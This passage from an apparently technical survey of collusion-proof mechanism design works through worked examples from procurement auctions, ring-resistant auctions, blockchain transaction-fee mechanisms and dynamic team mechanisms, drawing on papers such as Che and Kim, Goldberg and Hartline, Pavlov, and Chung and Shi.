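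If the buyer names suppliers 1 and 2 and applies the construction, its total payment is 0.5 and the pair keeps whatever supplier 3 does not receive. The pair can always report soft ground and keep 0.2. Supplier 3 then receives 0.3 for work that costs 0.5 on average, so it would rather stay out. Neither member of the pair needs private information to do this, so information rents cannot prevent it. Theorem 3 therefore requires payoffs that depend only on an agent's own type, or some other reason to expect that outsiders will not depend on what the coalition knows.

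### The three-supplier auction with two named members

In the three-supplier auction, each supplier's payoff depends only on its own cost. The buyer names suppliers 1 and 2 and pays them a total of 1/2. Supplier 3 keeps its auction terms, so if it reports the lowest cost, it does the job and receives the lower of the other two reports. The named pair pays supplier 3 out of the 1/2.

The general formula also determines how the pair divides the money. If $t_3$ is the payment to supplier 3, supplier 1 receives

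$$\frac14-\frac{t_3}{2}+\frac{\theta_2^2-\theta_1^2}{2}-\frac{\theta_2^3-\theta_1^3}{3},$$

and supplier 2 receives the rest. Suppose their costs are 0.4 and 0.7. If supplier 3's cost is 0.5, supplier 1 does the job and receives 0.322, a loss of 0.078, while supplier 2 receives 0.178 for doing nothing. If supplier 3's cost is 0.2, it does the job for 0.4. Supplier 1 then receives 0.122 and supplier 2 pays 0.022. Each named supplier expects the same profit as in the auction, but neither has a guarantee against losses.

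With honest reports, the pair's joint profit is $1/2-c$ whoever does the job. If one of the pair does it, the work costs them $c$, and if supplier 3 does it, they pay supplier 3 $c$. The average of $c$ is 1/3, so the pair earns 1/6 on average, as in the auction.

The pair would prefer to pay supplier 3 less, so suppose they report a lower cost $r$ instead of $c$. With probability $r$, supplier 3's cost is below $r$, and the pair saves $c-r$. If supplier 3's cost lies between $r$ and $c$, one of the pair does the job at a cost of $c$, which is what they would have paid supplier 3, so they neither gain nor lose. The expected gain is $r(c-r)$, which is largest at $r=c/2$. In effect, the pair makes supplier 3 a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $c/2$ and does the work itself for $c$ if supplier 3 refuses. This would raise the pair's average joint profit from 1/6 to 5/24.

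But the organiser of the coalition must first learn $c$. Under the plan, a member with cost $\theta$ does the job with probability $(1-\theta)(1-\theta/2)$ instead of $(1-\theta)^2$. Because high-cost members do more work, the expected rent per member rises from 1/12 to 1/8, so the pair needs 1/4 (6/24) but has only 5/24.

Other fractions of $c$ also leave the pair short:

| Reported cost as a fraction of $c$ | Pair's joint profit | Rent that members must receive | Shortfall |
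|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.042 |
| 3/4 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
| 1 (honest) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |

For a fraction $k$ between 0 and 1, the shortfall is $(1-k)^2/6$.

The colluding suppliers cannot gain at supplier 3's expense by using a more elaborate plan either. By Theorem 3, the arrangement that results from any feasible plan satisfies IC and IR for all three suppliers and costs the buyer 1/2. This is the lowest possible cost among arrangements that satisfy IC and IR and always get the job done. An arrangement achieves it only if it gives the job to the cheapest supplier and leaves no profit to a supplier with a cost of 1. These two features determine supplier 3's expected profit at every cost it might have, so no feasible plan can change that profit.

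That argument holds only if the buyer chose its cheapest rule, but the theorem also covers more generous ones. Suppose the original auction also paid supplier 3 a bonus of 0.2 whenever supplier 1 reported a cost below 1/2. Suppliers 1 and 2 could then submit their lower cost under supplier 2's name and a cost of 1 under supplier 1's, and pass the job between themselves afterwards. Supplier 3 would never receive the bonus, worth 0.1 on average, and the pair would keep that money. The pair's rents would not change, because each member would do the job as often as before. Supplier 3 would still do best by participating honestly.

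### Members who know each other's costs

If suppliers 1 and 2 can see each other's costs, perhaps because they share equipment or staff, they need no information rents. The plan to report $c/2$ then works, and the buyer still pays 1/2.

Supplier 3 wins only if its cost is below $c/2$, and it then receives $c/2$. Its expected profit falls by three quarters, from 1/12 to 1/48. If its cost is 0.2, its expected profit falls from 0.171 to 0.036. If its cost is 1/2 or more, it never wins. The pair gains 2/48 of the 3/48 that supplier 3 loses. The other 1/48 is wasted because the pair sometimes does work that supplier 3 could have done more cheaply.

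The mechanism does not protect supplier 3's earnings, but supplier 3 still has no reason to change its behaviour. Its report cannot change the price that the pair sets, only whether it accepts that price.

The average payments and profits in the example are as follows. The figures in the third row assume that supplier 3 takes part even when it expects a loss.

| Rule and behaviour | Buyer pays | Pair's joint profit | Supplier 3's profit |
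|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-bid auction, all honest | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Lowest-bid auction, pair colludes | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Fixed total shared by all three, pair copies the lower report | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.017 |
| Pair named, members do not know each other's costs | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Pair named, members know each other's costs | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.021 |

Supplier 3 is better off under the plain auction than under the collusion-proof mechanism when the pair knows its own costs. Making the named suppliers responsible for the buyer's bill also gives them a reason to limit what outsiders receive.

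A coalition with shared knowledge comes close to what *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) describes as the strongest model of collusion, in which the colluders act as one bidder and freely exchange items and side payments. The paper calls mechanism design under this model notoriously difficult and notes that earlier work often weakens the model. Theorem 3 still protects the buyer and the outsiders' incentives against such a coalition, but it does not limit the coalition's gain.

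A designer can also protect earnings by using a different payment rule. *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation* (Safronov, 2018) describes a rule under which each pair of agents compensate each other directly for the effects of their reports. If types are independent and each agent's payoff depends only on its own type, an honest agent receives the average payoff it would have had under the efficient outcome, whatever strategies the others use. This guarantee holds ex ante, before the agent learns its own type, so a supplier that already knows its cost is high can't rely on receiving that average.

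### Why the buyer must name two suppliers

Someone has to absorb the variation in the buyer's payments to outsiders, and one supplier cannot do it alone. Suppose the buyer names only supplier 1, leaves suppliers 2 and 3 on their auction terms, and fixes its total payment at 1/2. Supplier 1 then receives whatever is left. If its true cost is $\theta$ and it reports $r$, it expects

$$\frac12-2r^2+\frac{4r^3}{3}-\theta(1-r)^2.$$

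The first three terms are 1/2 minus the expected payments to the others, and the last is supplier 1's expected cost of doing the job. The derivative with respect to $r$ is $2(1-r)(\theta-2r)$, so supplier 1 does best by reporting $r=\theta/2$, half its true cost, even with no partner to collude with.

The buyer cannot correct this. Any extra payment to reward supplier 1 for honesty would have to come from the buyer, whose total would then vary, or from suppliers 2 and 3, whose ex post protection would then depend on supplier 1's report. With two named suppliers, each can fund the correction for the other. Che and Kim note in a footnote that, more generally, if the principal's payoff is constant, the ex post conditions can hold for at most $n-2$ of the $n$ agents.

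The buyer must also correctly name the two suppliers that may collude. Suppose it names suppliers 1 and 2, but supplier 1 is colluding with supplier 3. Supplier 2 is then an outsider with only an interim guarantee. If its cost is 0.9 and the other two report 0.5 and 0, it must pay about 0.079 although it does no work. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this coalition, or two separate coalitions with one named supplier in each.

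If the two named suppliers do not collude, the buyer loses nothing by naming them. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, and the buyer still pays 1/2, but the named suppliers take on more risk than the others.

### When an ex post mechanism exists

Theorem 3 is useful only if the buyer can achieve its desired outcome with an ex post mechanism. Che and Kim give a sufficient condition in Lemma 3, which they adapt from work by Mookherjee and Reichelstein and by Chung and Ely. Each agent's type must be a single number from an interval, and what an agent gets by staying out must not depend on its type. The decision rule must also make

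$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}s_i\big(q(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta\big)$$

nonnegative and nondecreasing in the report $\theta_i'$, for every combination of the others' types.

In procurement, we can define a supplier's type as its efficiency, so that a higher type means a lower cost. The derivative is then the probability that the supplier gets the job. Since this probability is never negative, the condition requires only that reporting a lower cost never reduces a supplier's chance of being hired, whatever the others report. Hiring the cheapest supplier satisfies this condition, with or without a maximum price.

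With two suppliers, the condition excludes the rule that the buyer hires supplier 1 if exactly one of the reported costs is below 1/2, and supplier 2 otherwise. Under this rule, each supplier has a 50 per cent chance of getting the job whatever it reports, if its rival is honest. A flat fee of 1/2 to each is therefore enough for IC and IR. But a supplier that learned its rival's report could choose its own to avoid the work, and no payments could make honesty best for it in every case.

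The condition restricts only the decision rule, not the payments in the buyer's original mechanism. In the earlier example, where the winner received the midpoint between its report and 1, honest reporting was best only on average. But the buyer still hired the cheaper supplier, so it can use the auction's payments instead, at the same average cost. According to Che and Kim, optimal decision rules satisfy the condition in many standard problems, including auctions, regulation and the provision of public goods. They add that problems with discrete types can be rewritten as problems with continuous ones.

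A buyer might want the ex post guarantee to cover the named suppliers too. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) studies a buyer of several identical units who wants honesty to be each supplier's best choice whatever the others report, and wants the mechanism to withstand collusion. If suppliers can exchange both money and units, the buyer must offer a fixed price per unit. If they cannot, more complex mechanisms are possible, but they are inefficient and may leave the buyer with no units. In the three-supplier example, a fixed price of 1/2 would leave the job undone one time in eight, when all three costs exceed 1/2. Che and Kim avoid this by relying on beliefs about costs and by letting the two named suppliers make losses.

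### When costs are correlated

Che and Kim leave the question open for correlated types, but they conjecture that a version of Theorem 3 holds for most patterns of correlation if the coalition has at least three members. If the coalition has only two, Laffont and Martimort's result is relevant again, since they found that collusion between two correlated agents hurts the principal.

The main obstacle is ex post individual rationality (IR), the requirement that no supplier ever makes a loss. If the buyer uses the correlation to leave suppliers no rent, each supplier expects to break even, whatever its cost. Ex post IR then requires it to break even in every case, because with no losses to offset them, any gains would make its expected profit positive.

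This conflicts with honest reporting. In the earlier example with costs of 1 or 2, where the buyer orders a job from both suppliers, each supplier would always have to receive exactly the cost it reported, so a supplier with a cost of 1 would report 2. The scheme in that example avoided this problem by making each supplier's payment depend on the other's report, but a supplier with a cost of 1 then gained 3 or lost 2. Those terms would not protect an outsider if its rivals colluded.

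Later results are mostly negative for a buyer that wants all the surplus. Guo (2024), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for full surplus extraction*, requires that no coalition's manipulation affect the designer's payoff. Under this requirement, for almost every distribution of types, there are some payoffs for which no standard mechanism extracts the full surplus. This does not refute Che and Kim's conjecture, because a mechanism may still exist for the payoffs a buyer faces. The buyer in Theorem 3 also has an extra advantage, since the theorem assumes that it can name two members.

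Which agents can collude matters, as well as how many. In *Coalition-Proof Mechanisms Under Correlated Information*, a preliminary draft, Guo studies efficient decisions when transfers among the agents must sum to zero and coalition members know one another's types. In one example with four agents, agent 1 has two possible types, which determine which of two options is efficient, and would gain 5 by misreporting the first type. Transfers can prevent manipulation if the possible coalitions are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, but not if they are {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

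In the second pattern, the two coalitions together include everyone, so any fine on one pair goes to the other, which then has a reason to misreport to trigger the fine. Guo treats each pair as a single agent and applies an older impossibility result for two agents. Whenever two coalitions could divide all the agents between them, there is some efficient decision rule that no such mechanism can implement, whatever the correlation.

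Guo gets around both negative results with an *ambiguous mechanism*. The designer commits to one transfer rule but announces several and does not reveal which one applies. The four-agent example has two possible rules, each the reverse of the other. If agent 1 reports honestly, its transfers average zero under both rules, and its payoff is 1. If it lies, its payoff before transfers is 6, and the transfers add 6 on average under one rule and subtract 6 under the other, for an average total of 12 or 0. An agent that judges every choice by its worst case compares 1 with 0 and reports honestly.

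For this approach, Guo proves that the designer can implement every efficient decision rule under almost every distribution of types, even when any coalition may form. The result depends on how agents respond to uncertainty about the rule. If agent 1 instead treats the two rules as equally likely, the transfers cancel out, and agent 1's expected payoff is 6 from lying and 1 from honesty.

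## Auctions in which the seller does not know who is in the ring

Che and Kim's protection for outsiders works only if the principal can name two members of the coalition. A seller who suspects a ring may not be able to name any of its members. The safest response is a rule under which no ring can gain by colluding.

### Prices that no bid can move

Suppose a seller has one good, and two bidders value it at 10 and 8. The seller holds a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, with a reserve (a minimum price) of 5. If both bid honestly, the winner pays 8 and earns 2. If they collude and the lower bidder stays away, the winner pays 5 and earns 5, so the ring gains 3 and the seller loses 3. If the seller instead posts a price of 7, it receives 7 whether or not the bidders collude.

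Goldberg and Hartline call a mechanism *t-truthful* if no coalition of up to $t$ agents can raise its total payoff by lying, even when members can pay one another. In their setting, each agent either gets what it wants or doesn't, and its private information is how much it values getting it. A posted price is *t-truthful* if each bidder's chance of getting the good depends only on its own bid. One member's bid then has no effect on what another member pays or receives, so the ring's total payoff is highest when each member maximizes its own payoff, which it does by bidding honestly.

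With only one good for sale, the posted price of 7 does not meet this condition, because both bidders would accept it. If the seller draws lots, an honest pair expects a joint profit of 2, the average of 3 and 1, but the pair earns 3 if only the bidder with value 10 comes forward. With two copies for sale, both bidders buy and the pair earns 4, and no joint lie improves on that. A seller with one good could offer it to a single bidder chosen in advance, but the good would go unsold if that bidder declined.

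Goldberg and Hartline prove that, for any $t\ge2$, only posted-price mechanisms are t-truthful. If the mechanism is deterministic, the seller must set a take-it-or-leave-it price for each bidder before reading any bids, though the prices may differ between bidders. A mechanism that stops every pair of bidders from gaining by colluding therefore also stops coalitions of any size.

To see why, let $x(b)$ be bidder 1's chance of winning with a bid of $b$. If its true value is $v$, bidding $b$ instead costs it at most $(b-v)[x(b)-x(v)]$. In a 2-truthful mechanism, bidder 2 cannot gain more than that from the lie. Now divide the move from $v$ to $b$ into $k$ equal steps, and apply the same limit to a bidder whose true value is the starting point of each step. Bidder 2's total gain is then at most

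$$\frac1k\,(b-v)\,[x(b)-x(v)],$$

which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. The same argument applies to a move from $b$ to $v$, so bidder 2's outcome cannot depend on bidder 1's bid at all.

This protection is expensive for a seller who knows little about demand. Suppose there are enough copies for everyone and valuations lie between 1 and $h$. Goldberg and Hartline consider bidders who all have the same valuation, drawn so that it is at least $v$ with probability $1/v$. Any posted price $p$ then sells with probability $1/p$, so it earns an average of 1 per bidder. A seller who knew the valuation would average $1+\ln h$, or about 5.6 if $h$ is 100.

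When goods are scarce, posted prices cannot guarantee any fixed share of the efficient outcome either. Suppose a seller has one good and three bidders, and wants to guarantee half of the efficient value. If only one bidder values the good at 1 and the others value it at 0, that bidder must win at least half the time, whichever bidder it is. With posted prices, a bidder's chance of winning cannot depend on the other bids, so if all three value the good at 1, the seller must sell at least 1.5 goods on average, but has only one.

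### Hiding a few bids in a random count

Goldberg and Hartline recover much of the lost revenue by accepting a small risk of manipulation. They call a randomised mechanism *t-truthful with high probability* if, for most of its random draws, a coalition of up to $t$ agents cannot gain by lying.

Their auction for a seller with enough copies for everyone uses a fixed list of possible prices, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each price, it counts the bidders who offered at least that much and rounds the count down to a point on a random grid. It then picks the price for which price times rounded count is highest. If both the prices and the grid points double at each step, the seller earns at least a quarter of what the best single price would have earned.

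A small ring can change a count only slightly, and rounding usually removes the change. Suppose 1,000 bidders offer at least some price, and the random grid has points at about 724 and 1,448. A ring of five can move the count only between 995 and 1,005, and every number in that range rounds down to 724. The ring can affect the rounded count only if a grid point falls within that range, and the probability of this is about 1.4 per cent. For $t$ colluders and a count of $m$, the probability that the ring can affect the rounded count at one or more of the prices that matter is of the order of $t/m$. The method therefore suits sales with many bidders and would not help a seller facing two.

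When only $k$ goods are for sale, Goldberg and Hartline set a price from a small random sample of bids and offer it to a random subset of the bidders, so that demand rarely exceeds supply. The risk of manipulation is then on the order of $t/k$. Their proof guarantees only 1/32 of the efficient welfare.

### When the ring also decides who takes part

A seller can also exploit the bidders' ignorance of one another's valuations, as Che and Kim's buyer exploited the suppliers' ignorance of one another's costs. That buyer's mechanism required the suppliers to join before they colluded, whereas *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) lets the ring form first and decide who takes part.

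In Pavlov's example, two bidders have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without collusion, the seller does best by selling to the bidder with the higher valuation if that valuation exceeds 1/2, and keeping the good otherwise. This brings in 5/12 on average, or about 0.417. A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 achieves this when bidders act separately, but a ring will pay only the reserve.

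Another auction charges each bidder a fixed fee of 5/24, and the bidders make all further payments to each other. This protects the seller from bidders who collude after joining. If they collude before joining, they can stay away whenever both valuations are below the total fee of 5/12.

In a third auction, a bidder who stays out pays nothing. A lone bidder gets the good for 5/9. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the good and pays its bid to the lower bidder, who pays the seller 5/9. In equilibrium, a bidder with valuation $\theta$ above 1/2 bids $\theta/3+13/36$, and a bidder with a lower valuation stays out. The good sells three quarters of the time, so the average revenue is again 5/12.

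The seller's average revenue, calculated from Pavlov's rules, is as follows. The lowest figure assumes that the ring joins whenever either valuation exceeds 5/12.

| Auction | Bidders act separately | Bidders collude after joining | Bidders collude before joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second price with a reserve of 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fixed fee of 5/24 each | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.344 |
| Price of 5/9 for each sale | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 |

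A ring facing the price of 5/9 would like to buy only when one of its members values the good at more than 5/9. But either bidder can veto this plan, and then both play the auction separately. A bidder with a valuation of 1 expects 0.375 from separate play and 0.360 from the plan, so it would veto the plan.

Such a bidder loses because its information rent depends on how often bidders with lower valuations win. Cancelling sales to bidders with valuations between 1/2 and 5/9 lowers the rent of everyone above that range by 0.029. The ring saves by not overpaying for the good, but each bidder's share of the saving is only 0.015.

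The seller's revenue depends on these vetoes and on the bidders not knowing each other's valuations. If they knew them, they could choose to buy only when the good was worth more than 5/9 to one of them, and the seller's revenue would fall to 0.384. Pavlov also assumes that a veto reveals nothing about the bidder who uses it.

For bidders with independent valuations from the same distribution, all of them in the ring, Pavlov gives an exact condition for the seller to lose nothing. Let $F$ be the distribution of valuations and $f$ its density. Let $\theta^*$ be the lowest valuation at which the seller would sell without collusion, and let $\Pi^*$ be its revenue. The condition is

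$$\theta^*+\frac{F(\theta^*)}{f(\theta^*)}\ge\frac{\Pi^*}{1-F^n(\theta^*)}.$$

The right-hand side is the average revenue per sale. In the example it is 5/9, and the left-hand side is 1, so the condition holds.

### Why an unsold good or an outsider helps

The published version of Che and Kim's *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* covers rings that leave some bidders out. The seller can still earn as much as it would without collusion if any one of three conditions holds: the good sometimes goes unsold in the optimal auction, at least one bidder is outside the ring, or there are several rings.

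Two new calculations illustrate the reasons. Suppose first that both bidders are in the ring and their valuations are spread evenly between 2 and 3. The seller's best auction without collusion always sells the good, for 7/3 on average. With collusion, if that auction treats the bidders alike, it must charge the ring 7/3 every time. The ring can plan to refuse when both valuations are below 2.1. Each bidder's share of the avoided losses is 0.006, and no bidder gives up more than 0.005 in rent, so nobody vetoes the plan.

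The vetoes fail here because a bidder with a valuation near 2 almost never wins, so dropping sales to such bidders hardly affects anyone else's rent. In Pavlov's example, the possibility of an unsold good protects the seller because a bidder at the cutoff of 1/2 wins half the time, and dropping sales to such bidders is costly to those with higher valuations.

An outsider now joins the auction, with a valuation also between 2 and 3, and bids it honestly. The good should go to whoever values it most, and without collusion the seller would earn 2.5 on average. Suppose the ring can buy the good for $2v-2.25$ when the outsider bids $v$. Otherwise the outsider gets it, at a price equal to the highest valuation the ring reports. The two ring members also make payments to each other so that honest bidding remains best for each when they act separately. On average, the seller then earns 5/3 from the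 ring and 5/6 from the outsider, for a total of 2.5.

A weighted sum of the two members' expected payoffs shows that the ring cannot agree on anything else. For each member, the sum gives weight 1/4 to the expected payoff when its valuation is 2 and 3/4 to the expected payoff when its valuation is 3. This sum equals the average of $2(M-v)$, counted as zero when the ring does not buy, where $M$ is the valuation of the member who receives the good. It is highest if the ring buys exactly when its highest valuation exceeds $v$, which is also the honest outcome. Any other purchasing plan lowers the sum, so some member would veto it at one of those two valuations.

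The outsider makes this possible because the seller no longer has to charge the same price for every sale. A ring with low valuations usually loses to the outsider and pays nothing, and when it wins, it pays a low price. With two rings, each can serve as the other's outsider.

If none of the three conditions holds, collusion may leave the seller worse off. According to the 2007 version of *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, the seller then does best by sometimes refusing to sell to any colluding bidder, even when it would have sold to them without collusion.

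Pavlov reached many of the same results independently. Che and Kim's analysis is broader because it covers partial rings and bidders whose valuations come from different distributions. Pavlov considers sellers who can stop ring members from passing the good among themselves, whereas Che and Kim assume that the seller cannot. Pavlov also adapts the optimal auctions to deal with multiple equilibria, since a collusion-proof auction may still earn the seller less than expected if bidders play a second, less favourable equilibrium.

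### Auctions that use a guess about who is colluding

In the example with an outsider, the seller has to know which bidder is outside the ring. Kudva and colleagues replace that knowledge with a prediction from a machine-learning classifier. They study sales of several identical items to bidders who each want one. In their model, the ring acts as a single bidder and can see all the bids.

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), every winner in such a sale pays the highest losing bid. A ring does best by having each member bid either its true valuation or zero. Suppose there are two items, the ring's two members value an item at 10 and 8 respectively, and two outsiders value one at 6 and 3. With honest bids, the ring wins both items for 6 each and earns 6. If the member with value 8 bids zero, the ring wins only one item but pays 3 and earns 7. The seller's revenue falls from 12 to 6,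 and an item goes to the outsider with value 6 instead of the member with value 8.

Kudva and colleagues prove that a seller can make up for the welfare lost under VCG by attracting one more honest bidder for each colluder, if all valuations come from the same distribution. A posted price has the opposite weakness, because the ring claims more items than it would if its members acted honestly, as in the earlier example with one item and three buyers.

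The C-PoP mechanism sets one price for everyone, based only on the trusted bidders' bids. It first offers the items to the trusted bidders, drawing lots if too many accept. Any items left over go to the suspected colluders. Suspected colluders therefore cannot influence the price, and extra claims from them cannot take items from trusted bidders.

The trusted bidders must not be able to lower their own price either, so C-PoP sets the price without using any winner's bid. It reads the trusted bids from the lowest upwards and never sets a price below a bid it has read. Suppose there are two items and the trusted bids are 9, 7, 4 and 2. The mechanism first reads 2 and 4 and can set a price of at least 4. If more information would improve the expected result, it also reads the 7, but the price must then be at least 7 and that bidder cannot win.

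Honest bidding is a dominant strategy for every bidder outside the ring, even if the classifier makes mistakes. It is also dominant for the ring as a whole if the classifier labels everyone correctly. If it makes mistakes, colluders whom it wrongly trusts can lower their bids to bring down the price, while colluders in the second group make extra claims for the items that remain.

An honest bidder whom the classifier wrongly suspects loses its place in the first round. Suppose one item remains for the second round, and three ring members also claim it. The honest bidder then has a one in four chance of getting the item, even if it values it more than anyone in the first round does. Its expected profit is lower, but it still has no reason to misreport its value, because changing its bid would not help.

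Kudva and colleagues bound the damage from these errors. They assume that valuations are independent draws from a distribution the seller knows, that the ring follows a particular bidding strategy, and that the correctly trusted honest bidders outnumber the $r$ items. The benchmark is the welfare C-PoP would produce if the wrongly trusted colluders were absent and everyone else bid honestly. Expected welfare falls short of this benchmark by at most

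$$|N_F|\;\mathbb E\big[\max\{0,\;V_1^{N_F}-V_{r+1}^{N_T}\}\big].$$

Here $N_F$ is the set of wrongly suspected honest bidders, $V_1^{N_F}$ is the highest valuation among them, and $V_{r+1}^{N_T}$ is the valuation ranked $r+1$ among the correctly trusted honest bidders. The same bound applies to the value of the items that honest bidders receive. The bound grows with the number of wrongly suspected honest bidders, but wrongly trusted colluders do not affect it. A seller should therefore prefer a classifier that misses some colluders to one that flags honest bidders. If the classifier flags nobody, C-PoP is the same as VCG.

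In simulations with 110 bidders and 10 items, Kudva and colleagues varied the share of colluders from 10 to 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, revenue under VCG fell to 49 per cent of its collusion-free level with uniformly distributed valuations and to 39 per cent with exponentially distributed ones. C-PoP with perfect labels kept at least 93 per cent in the uniform case and at least 80 per cent in the exponential case.

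With labels assigned by coin toss, C-PoP's worst result across revenue, total welfare and honest bidders' welfare was 80 per cent of the collusion-free level for uniform valuations and 57 per cent for exponential ones. The worst results were 24 and 38 per cent for posted prices, and 49 and 39 per cent for VCG. But once more than about 55 to 60 per cent of the bidders were colluding, honest bidders received more under VCG than under C-PoP with coin-toss labels, because the ring gave up items to keep the price down.

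### When the seller may join the ring

All these auctions rely on the seller following its own rules. In the opening example, a dishonest seller could ask the bidder with value 8 to bid 9.99. The other bidder would then pay 9.99 instead of 8, and the seller could share the extra 1.99 with its accomplice.

This is a practical concern in blockchains, where users bid for space in the next block of transactions and a miner chooses which bids to include. The blockchain's software then determines which of the included transactions go through, what they pay and how much the miner receives. It can also *burn* part of the payments, so that nobody receives that money. Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, regard collusion between a miner and a user as a greater risk than collusion among users, because large miners are easier to find than users, who come and go.

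Chung and Shi consider three requirements. *User incentive compatibility* means that honest bidding is each user's best choice, whatever the others bid, if the miner follows the rules. *Miner incentive compatibility* means that following the rules is the best choice for a miner acting alone. *c-side-contract-proofness* means that a miner and up to $c$ users cannot raise their joint payoff by deviating from the rules in any way, including by submitting fake bids.

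User incentive compatibility and resistance to collusion between the miner and a single user are enough to imply that the miner earns nothing from fees. For a deterministic mechanism, let $p$ be the lowest bid that gets a particular user's transaction through, given the other bids. User incentive compatibility requires the user to pay exactly $p$ if the transaction goes through, so the user's payoff depends only on whether its bid is above or below $p$. If the miner's revenue differed between two bids on the same side of $p$, the user could choose the one that paid the miner more without lowering its own payoff, then split the gain with the miner.

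The miner's revenue also cannot jump at $p$. If it rose by 1 there, a user whose valuation was 0.01 below $p$ could bid $p$, lose 0.01 and bring the miner 1. A similar deviation rules out a fall. The revenue therefore stays the same as each user's bid drops to zero in turn. Since it is zero when all bids are zero, it must always be zero. Chung and Shi extend the result to randomised mechanisms. It holds whether or not blocks have limited space and whether or not the software burns payments.

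If space is also limited, no transaction can go through. Suppose a bid of 5 succeeded. Now add users who each value a place at 5.01, with more of them than the block can hold, so that at least one misses out. The miner can ask that user to bid 5, put it in the original bidder's place and ignore the additional bids. The user gains because its transaction goes through for at most 5, while the miner earns zero as always. Their joint gain contradicts the requirement.

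When block space is limited, therefore, no mechanism that ever processes a transaction can be both incentive compatible for users and resistant to collusion between the miner and a single user. This holds even without requiring miner incentive compatibility. With unlimited space, a posted price satisfies all three of Chung and Shi's requirements if the software burns everything users pay. Ethereum's fee rule, EIP-1559, approximates this when blocks have room for everyone willing to pay the price.

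*Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) reaches a related conclusion from different requirements. If a mechanism is simple for both users and miners to follow honestly and withstands their collusion, the miner's expected revenue cannot depend on how many users take part.

In *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024) replace side-contract-proofness with *OCA-proofness*, which requires the honest outcome to be the best available to the miner and all users together. They prove that when demand exceeds block space, no mechanism with truthful bidding, even a randomised one, can combine this requirement with user and miner incentive compatibility.

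*A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) summarises the OCA results more cautiously, leaving open the possibility that a randomised mechanism might work if the colluders did not know the random draws and if multiplying all bids by the same number could change who succeeds. Such a mechanism still could not guarantee more than 0.842 of the efficient welfare, according to *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*.

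Gafni also shows that if a mechanism breaks ties consistently and resists collusion between the miner and any two users, it resists collusion between the miner and any number of users. The proof splits a large conspiracy into small changes to one user's bid. With a large change, that user might lose 10 while three others gain 4 each, so no single partner could cover the loss. But in at least one of the small changes, one partner gains more than the user loses, so the miner and those two users can profit without the others. Resisting collusion between the miner and one user is not enough, because some mechanisms that do so fail when the miner colludes with two.

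Chung and Shi avoid their impossibility result by changing how they count the cost of cheating. On Bitcoin, a user cannot withdraw a failed bid, and a later block may accept it, so an inflated or fake bid may still cost the coalition money. In the worst case, the coalition loses the difference between the bid and the true value. Chung and Shi count a fraction $\gamma$ of that amount as a cost of cheating.

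Their *burning second-price auction* uses this cost. Suppose a block holds four bids, of 10, 8, 6 and 3, and that $\gamma=1$. The two highest bidders have their transactions confirmed and pay 6 each. The miner receives 9, the sum of the two losing bids, and the software burns the other 3. If the miner persuades the user who bid 6 to bid 7, the miner earns 1 more, but the user may later have to pay 1 more than the transaction is worth, so the coalition gains nothing once it counts this cost.

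To resist larger coalitions or work with a smaller $\gamma$, the auction must choose winners by lottery from the highest bids, and more of the block goes unused. For example, if the block has room for 100 bids, $\gamma = 1/2$ and a miner can collude with up to two users, the auction can pick 20 winners at random from the top 80 bids. The number of transactions that go through approaches zero as $\gamma$ does.

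## Long-running teams in which each honest member is guaranteed an expected payoff

Each auction discussed so far leads to a single decision. A team that shares equipment or a budget for years makes a series of decisions, and its members keep learning things that the others cannot see. Liu (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, points out that such settings give agents more opportunities to collude. The designer here aims to maximize the team's total surplus rather than profit.

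### Paying each member what the others report

The *team mechanism* pays each member an amount equal to the utility that the others report. Each member then receives its own utility plus everyone else's, so it wants the total maximised by the designer and has no reason to mislead the designer. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) constructs an efficient, ex post incentive-compatible mechanism for many periods, but it does not balance its budget, so someone outside the team may have to supply money.

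*A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) shows how two members can take that money from the unbalanced team mechanism. In every round, each member privately learns its value for a proposal, which is equally likely to be 1000 or −1. If the designer approves the proposal, each member gets its own value. Otherwise, both get nothing. The efficient rule is to approve unless both values are −1.

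A member whose value is −1 can report 1000 instead. The effects, including the team mechanism's payments, are these:

| Partner's value and report | Member's payoff if honest | Member's payoff if it exaggerates | Partner's gain from the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 999 | 999 | 1001 |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | 999 |

A member never gains by lying, as ex post incentive compatibility requires, but a lie lowers its own payoff by at most 2 and raises its partner's by about 1000. If both always report 1000, each earns 1499.5 per round on average instead of 999.5, and the payments from outside rise from 999.5 to 2000 per round.

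The two members can do this without a side contract if each reports 1000 whenever the other did so in the previous round and reports honestly otherwise. When one member reports 1000, the designer approves the proposal whatever the other reports, so the other gains nothing by reporting its true value of −1. It would also lose about 500 in the next round, when its partner would report honestly. Neither member gains by breaking the pattern even in a known final round, and the loss from starting it is at most 2.

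### Sharing the cost equally

Athey and Segal show how to balance the budget when types are independent. In their balanced mechanism, each member receives the amount by which its new report changes the others' total expected utility, and the others share the cost equally. The designer calculates the change using the others' reports from the previous round. Csóka shows that two members can exploit this delay at the expense of a third.

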